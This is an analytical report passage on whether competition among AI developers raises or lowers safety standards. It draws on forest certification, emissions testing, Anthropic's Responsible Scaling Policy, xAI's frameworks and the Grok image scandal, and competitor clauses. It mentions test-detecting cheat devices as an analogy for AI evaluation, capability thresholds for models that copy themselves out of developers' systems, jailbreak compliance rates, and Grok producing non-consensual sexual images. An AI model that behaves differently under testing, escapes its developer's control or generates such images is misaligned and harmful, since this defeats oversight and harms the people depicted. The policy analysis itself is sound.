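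The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that industry-backed schemes then moved towards the FSC's standards, largely because critics kept comparing the schemes in public and the weaker ones had to justify the gaps. McDermott, Cashore and Noah wrote in *Differences that 'matter'?* (2008) that competition between schemes itself created considerable demand for transparent ways to compare them.

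Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, found that researchers who disagreed about the direction of forest standards were often measuring different things. One scheme may cover more subjects while another gives more specific instructions or sets a more demanding target. When they compared the two American schemes, they found that both had become more prescriptive, but the gap between them had widened because the FSC had done so to a greater extent. The FSC's added requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, whereas many of the SFI's may have benefited them.

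So the looser rival did not weaken the stricter scheme's rules, and it improved its own mostly where doing so cost little. This is good evidence about written rules but weak evidence about the condition of the forests. It also doesn't show whether the FSC would have tightened its rules as much without a competitor. Research on private standards in general has the same weakness, and *Regulation and Economic Globalization* describes most of it as largely descriptive and anecdotal.

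AI resembles forestry quite closely in this respect. Developers publish their safety frameworks, and METR and others compare them, so a company with a vague framework or none at all is easy to identify. The forest schemes suggest that public criticism will get such a company to write something down, but that it will favour commitments that cost little, such as a risk assessment it would have done anyway. It would be less likely to promise to hold back a finished model, which could cost it a great deal of revenue. Anyone looking for a race to the top among AI developers should therefore count the expensive commitments that followers adopt, and give much less weight to the number of documents they publish.

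Comparing the safeguards in use is much harder. An outsider can try to get around a model's filters, but can't easily test whether a spy could steal the model.

### When a large market insists on the stricter rule

Companies are more likely to act on criticism when ignoring it would lose them sales. Federal law allows California to set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and other states may adopt California's limits. Few carmakers want to lose that many customers, so they build cars that comply. Once they have paid for the cleaner design, they have less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and may even welcome them if a rival doesn't have a cleaner design yet. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to about California's level. The political scientist David Vogel named this pattern the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*.

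Vogel's evidence consists of case histories, so it provides no effect size to compare with those for bonds and garages. The mechanism also works only if the strict market is too large to abandon, selling one strict version everywhere is cheaper than making a looser version for everyone else, and regulators can check the product.

Volkswagen installed devices in its cars that could guess when a car was being tested and change how it behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that modeled cheating across the car industry using data from outside the laboratory, which is more reliable. Cheating was more common where competition was fiercer, measured both by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose. A strict law can improve performance on the official test while competition worsens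 performance that the test doesn't measure.

California and the EU are large markets, and both have laws on the most capable AI models. How much those laws affect the rest of the world probably depends on the safeguard. A developer that uses the same trained model everywhere has to protect it from theft everywhere, and it has little reason to repeat its main safety tests for each country. Those practices could spread as clean engines did. But a developer can adjust a filter on dangerous requests for each country much more cheaply than a carmaker can redesign an engine. It can also launch late in a strict market, or not at all. Rules that apply only to products on sale also do not cover a model that a company uses solely for its own research, though someone could steal that model too.

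Laws also need enforcement, which is rarely complete. In 2010, New York audited its testing garages nearly 7,000 times, sometimes undercover, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. Yet Bennett and colleagues found that garages tested cars leniently during the same period. The study of government debt is a little more encouraging, because it found that pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

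### Harm to people who are not customers

Investors who lose money on a badly rated bond can stop trusting the rating agency, and shoppers who care about forests can look for a different label. The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the developer responsible, so they could not respond by switching to a competitor. Emissions testing is the closest comparison, because the driver and the garage both gain from a false pass while everyone who breathes the exhaust is harmed. The standard slipped there even though a government had written it and could close garages that broke it, whereas AI developers still write many of their own safety rules.

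Car exhaust does its damage gradually, so a state that discovers cheating on emissions tests has time to tighten them. A single AI disaster could do most of its harm before anyone could learn from it, which makes the slow corrections in these other industries less reassuring.

AI developers differ from garages in two ways that favour higher standards. When a garage passes a car that pollutes too much, a neighbouring garage loses only some customers. AI developers share the danger from one another's mistakes, so each has a selfish reason to want the others to be careful. There are also only a few leading AI developers, compared with more than 11,000 garages in New York, and a small group can watch one another more closely.

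## Did Anthropic's split from OpenAI make other developers adopt stricter rules?

Anthropic is the best available test of whether a breakaway developer with stricter rules can raise standards among AI developers. It has competed with OpenAI for more than five years and has said it wanted rivals to copy its rules.

### Why the founders left

The people who left OpenAI at the end of 2020 had themselves done much to speed up AI. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of them developed "scaling laws" in 2019, which describe how predictably a model improves when developers make it larger and train it on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, one of the first large language models. They came to believe that progress would probably stay fast, and that nobody knew how to make a very powerful system behave reliably.

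Amodei has said that OpenAI's leaders did not take the dangers seriously enough. The journalist Karen Hao, in her history of OpenAI, describes a struggle over control as well. She writes that Amodei and others felt Altman had let them think they had a say over the deal with Microsoft and the release of GPT-3 when he had already made up his mind. One person who left with Amodei told her they had to go quickly because the cost of training a leading model kept rising and a new company would soon be unable to catch up.

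Anthropic's founders meant to compete at the frontier from the start, and the reasons the company gave for this in March 2023 were mostly about research. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also thought that if large models were very dangerous, researchers would need to study them to prove it.

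The argument that a careful lab raises other labs' standards became prominent later that year. In his prepared remarks at the Bletchley summit in November, Amodei (2023) called for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries build on each other's safety policies. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that announcing a policy was supposed to encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, which might become industry standards or laws. When a model reached a dangerous level, Anthropic would add safeguards and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act too. A lab with weak models could not persuade others this way, because it would have no dangerous abilities to report.

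### What the first policy required

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for work with dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at the second level and concentrated on the third, ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2023).

A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks.

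Before training a model of this kind, Anthropic had to improve its security so that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to be able to steal it and hostile states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could release the model only if leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each subject trying to get serious help with mass-casualty weapons and failed. It promised to pause training or delay the release if the safeguards were not ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

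To avoid discovering a dangerous ability too late, the policy required Anthropic to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, and every three months regardless. Effective computing power counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective computing power to reach the danger level. A model just below the threshold at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of that level.

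Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. A designated officer reported to the board and the Trust every quarter. Companies that distributed Anthropic's models had to accept the same or similar safety measures.

Anthropic also ruled out counting other companies' models as part of the existing danger when judging how much danger a model added, because that could start a race to the bottom. It allowed itself an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

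These were demanding promises for 2023, but Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. It also left the fourth level undefined, promising to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

### Who followed, and what they copied

Anthropic claimed in 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". This is fair for OpenAI but somewhat understates how long Google took. Other events also gave each of the main developers that followed Anthropic a reason to publish its framework when it did.

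| Framework | Published | Months after Anthropic's | What else happened around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | The Bletchley summit and the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman, both in November |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | The Seoul summit, the same month |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | The deadline for companies that had signed up at Seoul, the same month |

Counts of the companies that followed Anthropic vary slightly. Williams and Freund count eleven, or twelve with Anthropic, while an October 2025 figure also credited to GovAI is thirteen organisations. The most likely reason is a difference over which documents qualify as a framework.

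OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework resembled Anthropic's policy in structure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two in detail in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Once safeguards were in place, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower in every area, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or lower.

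In some respects OpenAI went further than Anthropic. It promised to test its models each time effective computing power doubled, which is twice as often as Anthropic. Its policy also covered persuasion, which Anthropic's did not treat as a source of catastrophe. In a race to the top, the second company should improve on the first, as OpenAI did in these respects.

OpenAI was less demanding where the rules would have burdened it more. Its framework put less emphasis than Anthropic's on protecting models from theft. It also allowed development to continue until a model reached the Critical level, for example by being able to copy itself out of OpenAI's own systems. Mowshowitz objected that a company should stop before it has built such a model. OpenAI has since narrowed the gap on theft by requiring security controls at the High level.

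As with the forest schemes, the less demanding elements spread more easily than the more demanding ones. NVIDIA's later framework has risk tiers like Anthropic's but no promise to stop at the highest tier.

There is some evidence that a safeguard that took a lot of work also spread. Anthropic says that some companies have introduced filters on biological weapons similar to the ones it switched on in May 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Holden Karnofsky, 2026) describes the work Anthropic's filters required. Engineers had to build them into its products and keep running costs low, while other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked and get partner companies to run the same filters. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have done all this without something very much like its policy, though he is unsure that the result was worth so much effort.

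Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, so he has a stake in how it is judged. But he is frank about what the old policy did badly, and his account of its effect inside the company is fairly convincing. The effect on other companies is harder to establish. Those that added safeguards in 2025 were responding to their own test results and might have chosen similar filters without Anthropic's example.

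### Who else could claim the credit

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from outside Anthropic. Amodei told the Bletchley summit that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had suggested it. Karnofsky says he worked with the center's evaluation team, ARC Evals (later METR), in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. A week after Anthropic published its policy, ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general case for such policies. In a copy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, the team said it had been consulting several parties.

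If ARC Evals was already talking to several parties, another company might have adopted such a policy first without Anthropic. But that company would have needed a chief executive who cared enough to do the work. Amodei said that he spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, wrote several drafts from scratch and came up with the system of levels, while another founder spent half their time on it. The people who proposed the idea also had ties to the company that first adopted it. Paul Christiano, who developed it with ARC Evals, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

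The British government may also deserve some credit for developers adopting these policies. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked leading companies to describe their safety policies, including their approach to "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and that this had motivated it to publish its own. The government's phrase closely resembles ARC Evals', so officials had probably been listening to the same people.

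Anthropic's policy did not come from the British request, because Anthropic had already announced in March 2023 that it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. But the request gave OpenAI and Google a reason to put safety policies in writing that autumn, whether or not Anthropic had done so.

The Seoul summit explains why most of the later companies followed better than Anthropic's example does. The companies that signed there had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Meta did not follow Anthropic's example for well over a year, then published in the month of the deadline, which looks much more like keeping a promise to governments than catching up with a rival. Anthropic may still have helped indirectly, because governments could more easily ask for a kind of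 document that leading companies had already written.

Expected regulation influenced even the first policy. Anthropic said it designed its commitments in the spirit of ARC Evals' proposal "as well as emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US. The policy also overlapped with voluntary commitments Anthropic and other companies made at the White House in July 2023.

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have said that it wrote its framework because of Anthropic. When OpenAI introduced its framework, it gave a different reason, that the study of frontier risks had "fallen far short of what is possible and where we need to be". But a company is unlikely to announce that it copied a competitor founded by its own former staff, so the lack of a statement is only weak evidence against Anthropic's claim.

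The evidence for Anthropic's influence is strongest for OpenAI. The two companies published their frameworks three months apart, and both frameworks tied tests to growth in "effective compute" and set levels at which work had to stop. But the similarities might come from ARC Evals' proposal or from the companies' shared history. A cautious reading is that Anthropic caused the first frameworks to appear some months earlier and influenced their contents, but that governments did more to spread them to companies that were not already interested.

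### From company policy to law

Amodei told the summit that a responsible scaling policy was a prototype for regulation, not a substitute. Anthropic's policy has had some success as a prototype. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all call for the largest developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic said its policy was meant to encourage such rules, and Williams and Freund, who do not work for Anthropic, also credit the company frameworks for them.

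The most demanding parts of the original policy did not become law. Karnofsky considers the requirement to have such a policy a substantial part of the most promising recent legislation, but he sees nothing close to a law that requires specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, and they find it much easier to require what companies already do. Voluntary practices that barely slow companies down can therefore become law quite readily, but a pause is unlikely to, because no company has ever carried one out.

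Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would produce clear evidence of danger, but it admits that this mostly failed. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high, and laboratory trials with human volunteers take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but found that such ambiguous evidence made a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

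Anthropic's record on legislation is also mixed. In 2024 it lobbied against parts of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have gone further than SB 53.

Still, laws can bind companies that would never follow Anthropic voluntarily, and they can require things that voluntary policies leave out. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that Bengio and colleagues summarised no longer included persuasion. But in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and it covers "harmful manipulation". Anthropic's policy had never treated that as a catastrophic risk, so the law seems to have pushed OpenAI further on this than Anthropic's example did. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond the law in places.

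### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics argue that Anthropic has done more to accelerate AI than to make it safer. Some of their evidence predates the company. According to Hao, Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips in OpenAI's new supercomputer to train GPT-3, while some colleagues wanted to increase model size more gradually. The model's release in 2020 then stirred interest in large language models at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies. This is a serious criticism of the founders' judgement but weak evidence about the effect of the split, because they were working for OpenAI at the time. If they had stayed, they would presumably have kept building larger models there.

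Anthropic did not start the chatbot boom either, though it had the chance. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google's leaders treated it as an emergency. Anthropic had begun offering Claude to customers by March 2023. The delay was closer to a year than to the six months Amodei later recalled, although preparing a newly trained model for sale always takes some time.

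Anthropic gave up the chance to be first by holding Claude back, which is good evidence that its founders meant what they said. But it also shows that one company's restraint can achieve little when others are close behind, because developers were rushing to release chatbots within months anyway, Anthropic among them.

Anthropic said it could now release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A rule like that restrains a company only while it is ahead. Once its rivals catch up, it can release a new model whenever someone else has just released a similar one, so several companies that all follow the rule can still push one another to release models quickly.

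Anthropic's later conduct looks even less like restraint. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that it was telling investors about plans for a model ten times as capable as the most powerful then available. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which became popular with programmers, and that October it released a test version of a model that could operate a computer by itself. Critics of these releases concede that none was a great advance on what rivals had, but a competitor does not have to be far ahead to make others hurry. Anthropic has since announced a single funding round of $65 billion, so by now it adds far more to the competition than OpenAI lost when a few researchers left.

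We don't know how much faster AI has advanced as a result. In Gan's model, a fivefold increase in safety research offset the arrival of a third lab, but that is only a rough guide to how much a race to the top may have to achieve. A dozen published frameworks and better filters on questions about biology are real improvements, but they do not come close to showing a change of that size.

In 2023, Anthropic described a "difficult trade-off" between accelerating a dangerous technology and leaving the most careful researchers with models too weak to learn from. It said it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up other developers. It also argued that a safety-minded company needs practical experience applying new safety research to real products.

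This reply is a better explanation of why Anthropic trains frontier models than of why it sells them. In 2022 Anthropic trained Claude without selling it, and studied it for months before offering it to customers. But the more capable model it described to investors in spring 2023 was going to cost about a billion dollars over 18 months, and few investors would pay that for a model that never earned anything.

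## What happened when developers with looser rules entered?

xAI is the best-known developer to have entered the field complaining that other labs were too restrictive. Musk objected mainly to limits on what a chatbot may say, and in 2025 he turned the same complaint on his own product. That June he said that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was too "woke" and relied too heavily on "legacy media", and announced that xAI would retrain it, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. He still sells Grok this way. When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, he called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

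xAI's conduct is better evidence of how it handles dangerous abilities than Musk's complaints about "woke" chatbots, which don't establish that the company is careless. A chatbot can be blunt about politics and still refuse to help anyone make a pathogen. Musk has also called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter regulation (Fortune, 2025).

### Grok 4 without a system card

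xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published no system card with it. Safety researchers at two rival labs objected in public. Boaz Barak of OpenAI remarked that even DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with weak safeguards, "at least sometimes requires jailbreak", meaning a trick to get around its refusals. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He accepted that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own, but said they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found, as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported.

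Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was false to say xAI had done no testing. He may have been right, but outsiders cannot distinguish a company that tests a model and publishes nothing from one that does no tests. xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed. Google and OpenAI had both recently released models before their system cards were ready, so this standard was already declining when xAI weakened it further.

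Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, tested the model itself. In its catalogue entry, *Grok 4*, Microsoft warns that the model was less aligned than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft has little reason to exaggerate the faults of a product it sells, so this is fairly strong evidence that Grok 4's safeguards were weaker than its rivals'.

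xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the model. It reports that the version on xAI's website scored 71% on a test of practical virology problems, where human experts score 22%. xAI ran that test with the safeguards off and noted that a high score shows a greater ability to help with weapons, not necessarily a greater risk. It had also put filters against biological and chemical weapons on all its products. With safeguards on, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of plainly harmful questions, but it complied with 14% of harmful requests in a test where it could use tools and act on its own.

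These results and safeguards are respectable, but the card doesn't date the tests or the filters, so it doesn't show what xAI had done by 9 July. For six weeks, the public could use a model that far outscored experts on this test, with no account of any safeguards to prevent someone from using it to make a weapon.

### What xAI has promised since

xAI was one of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month xAI (2025) released a draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development", and said a new version would follow within three months. It took six.

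xAI's August 2025 framework was more specific than many. It set two numerical limits for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. The limit on lying was very lenient, and Grok 4, which lied 43% of the time, met it without much to spare. Still, outsiders could compare both limits with published results.

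Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI soon afterwards released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in breach of the new framework. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had spotted the breach in xAI's own documents. California's governor had just signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies, so a similar breach could be illegal in future.

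In December, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with SB 53 and kept both limits. The version of 30 June 2026 is quite different. In it, xAI (2026) follows the EU's code of practice, and in several respects the rules are stricter:

- The 2025 versions relied on the model's ordinary refusals to prevent cyberattacks, while the new one treats them as a core danger that needs its own tests and filters.
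- xAI used to claim only that its security could stop thieves who were not working for a state. It now promises a security goal that takes in state-sponsored attackers as well.
- xAI must judge a model's risks acceptable before releasing it.

But xAI has removed both numerical limits and the names of the tests, so nobody outside the company can now work out which result would stop a release. SB 53 may be part of the reason, because a law that makes companies keep their promises also gives them a reason to make vague ones. However, xAI kept the numbers in December, when it already knew what the law required.

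SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Musk later renamed it SpaceXAI (CNA, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*). The company has become much better at publishing system cards. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is about 40 pages long and is dated 12 August, the day the model went on sale in the EU.

On an internal hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of requests that were harmful or could be put to harmful use, compared with 22.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is right, xAI, which has a reputation for loose rules, is now stricter about hacking than the labs it criticises. But xAI wrote the test, and a developer can easily make its model do well on its own test. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, compliance with jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on xAI's own set of attacks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public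 test.

The biology results show why the missing limits matter. Grok 4.6 scored 67% on the virology test, still about three times the experts' score. SpaceXAI concludes that the model is below its framework's safety thresholds, but the framework in force gives no figure for them. The description of the filters' coverage has also narrowed, from all of xAI's products for Grok 4 to "some deployment surfaces" for Grok 4.6, though that may only be a change of wording.

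xAI has moved towards the other labs in what it publishes, and probably in its safeguards against weapons and hacking, but it has moved less in letting outsiders check. It still objects to its rivals' methods. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". This is apparently a criticism of Anthropic, whose Fable 5 is labelled "with fallback" in the card's charts. In September SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 with "safety upgrades", according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

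### Models that anyone can download

xAI runs its latest models on its own computers, so it can tighten a filter overnight or close a user's account. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either. Users run their own copies, with whatever filters they like or none, and can retrain a copy until it stops refusing. If someone discovers a dangerous weakness a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one.

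This lowers the minimum level of protection across the industry, because someone refused by every other developer can use the best downloadable model instead. It also weakens the case for safeguards at other developers, who can argue that their own models add little extra risk. Some leading labs have since written this argument into their rules.

Outside researchers can study open models closely, and small companies can build on them without depending on a rival. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models would also be safer because more people could inspect them. Wider inspection helps people find flaws, but it does little to fix them in copies that have already been downloaded. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote more cautiously that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta has not stopped releasing open models, but it no longer presents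 openness as the answer to almost every safety worry. The change came as Meta set out to build superintelligence, so competition may explain it as well as caution does.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are harder to describe as dissenters, because they operate under Chinese regulation and haven't made a point of rejecting American labs' rules. They have released many of the strongest open models, and none of the three has published a safety framework. Their motives don't affect the safety floor, though, because a downloaded model works the same way whether or not its developer objected to Anthropic's policies.

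The gap between open and closed models is now small on some tasks and large on others. The Grok 4.6 card includes results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of these results come from tests that outside firms ran.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software projects (DeepSWE) | 69% | 59% | 74% |
| Very long software projects (SWE-Marathon) | 48.1% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
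| Software integration and fault-finding (APEX-SWE) | 48.0% | 43.9% | 63.7% |
| Electronic design (EEBench) | 38.3% | 51.4% | 61.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was still Anthropic's main Opus model in early July 2026. By August a model that anyone could download had overtaken it on two of these four tests and nearly matched it on a third. This suggests that downloadable models lag the best closed models by months on much software work, although the closed models have improved again since.

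Coding scores are only a rough guide to how well a model could help with a weapon. How far open models trail closed ones also matters less here than whether they are capable enough to help. In the summer of 2025, Grok 4 did much better than experts on virology problems. If open models trail by a year or less on biology too, a downloadable model of about that ability probably exists already, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters have no effect on it.

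The lag may also shrink because developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. xAI promises measures against distillation in its frameworks, saying that it reproduces advanced abilities quickly and with far less computing power. A developer with looser rules can therefore benefit from a stricter developer's research without adopting its safeguards.

### How the developers compare

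The most systematic comparison of developers' practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

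Two of the six areas come closest to measuring what companies do. "Risk assessment" covers tests they have run rather than promised, and "current harms" includes safety test scores and serious incidents.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
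| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F | C− |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The gap between the looser developers and the leaders mostly widened between these two editions, whereas it should have narrowed if competition were pulling the looser developers up. Only Meta improved, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The experts saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a worrying test result to a decision about release. Mistral, a French company, came last even though Europe has some of the strictest AI laws.

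The grades are less precise than they look. On the American scale that the institute uses, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a D− at 0.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and xAI missed a D− by 0.05. The institute also added two indicators this time, on serious incidents and military use, both in the area where xAI got an F, so some of xAI's fall may come from the new indicators. The institute gathered its evidence before xAI released its June framework and Grok 4.6 card, which might have raised xAI's score a little.

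The index rewards openness as well as safety. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, so a company that takes precautions but doesn't disclose them will probably score badly. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement about superintelligence, which measures agreement with campaigners more than it measures safeguards. Correcting for these problems would probably still leave a large difference between Anthropic and xAI, but it might change the order of the bottom five.

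### From scandal to law

A careless company can also raise standards by accident if the harm it does leads governments to act. The images people made with Grok are the best test of this so far.

From the summer of 2025, people used Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, to make sexually explicit pictures of real people without their consent. Most of the victims were women and girls, and some of the images were illegal child sexual abuse material. By early January 2026 users were making nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images, according to *Grok and @grok on X* by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families. xAI first responded by putting the feature behind a paywall, which Common Sense Media condemned as a "business model that puts profits ahead of kids' safety". On 22 January the group rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable".

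xAI's system card had not warned of any of this. The Grok 4 card describes filters against child sexual abuse material and a policy of refusing requests for it, but its tests of harmful requests measured how the chatbot handled text. The damage came from image generation. A developer can publish good results for one part of a product while another part has hardly any protection, so a system card is reassuring only about the things it covers.

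Governments reacted quickly. In January 2026, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X. The EU then banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The National Law Review reported that the ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that entered into force in July.

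The timing makes it likely that Grok contributed to the ban, but it is weak evidence that the EU would not have acted otherwise. Software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years. In May 2025, before the Grok scandal, the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Lawmakers were already worried about such images, and the scandal gave them a famous example and a reason to act faster.

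The ban also changes little for developers that already refuse to make such images. It raises the minimum standard by forcing the least careful companies to do the same, but it came after many people had been harmed. Despite the scandal, the same package postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover other kinds of harm, to December 2027 and August 2028.

A developer with looser rules can resist new laws as well as provoke them. xAI has sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). Yet xAI publishes a summary of this kind for the European market, so it evidently can disclose this information when a large market requires it. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary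 of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) was updated for Grok 4.6 on the day that model went on sale in Europe.

Scandals are most likely to lead to regulation when the harm is visible, common and easy to blame on one company. The harm from the Grok images met all three conditions, and lawmakers could act while it was still going on. Poor protection against model theft, or a missing filter on questions about pathogens, is unlikely to cause such a scandal before it contributes to a catastrophe.

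## How have leading developers rewritten their rules in response to rivals?

Several leading developers have competitor clauses in their safety frameworks, which make their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The usual justification is that when a rival is careless, a developer's own models add little risk.

The argument depends on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to some baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI call marginal risk generally sensible to measure, partly because nobody can estimate the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe with much confidence. But the choice of baseline matters greatly. The baseline is fixed if a developer compares its model with those available in 2023. If it instead uses what competitors sell now, the baseline becomes riskier each time a competitor does something careless, and an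 unchanged model can look safer every year.

Companies in other industries rarely argue this way. As Williams and colleagues point out, an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more people. Biologists sometimes make the same argument about a virus that many laboratories already handle, but they work under strict government oversight.

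### How the exceptions grew

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of another developer only in an extreme emergency, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it replaced this with a much more ordinary condition. Anthropic might now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and note that Anthropic put it in a footnote.

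Google DeepMind followed in February 2025, saying that whether it adopted its own safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry uses them. It may also accept weaker security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

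Meta's framework, also from February 2025, counts a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Taken literally, this test could let two companies with equally dangerous models each point to the other's model and conclude that its own was not critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with tools already available, and Microsoft specifically mentions open-weight models.

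OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is the most careful of these. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards for that kind of danger, but only if it

- judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change,
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and
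- shares information to back up that claim.

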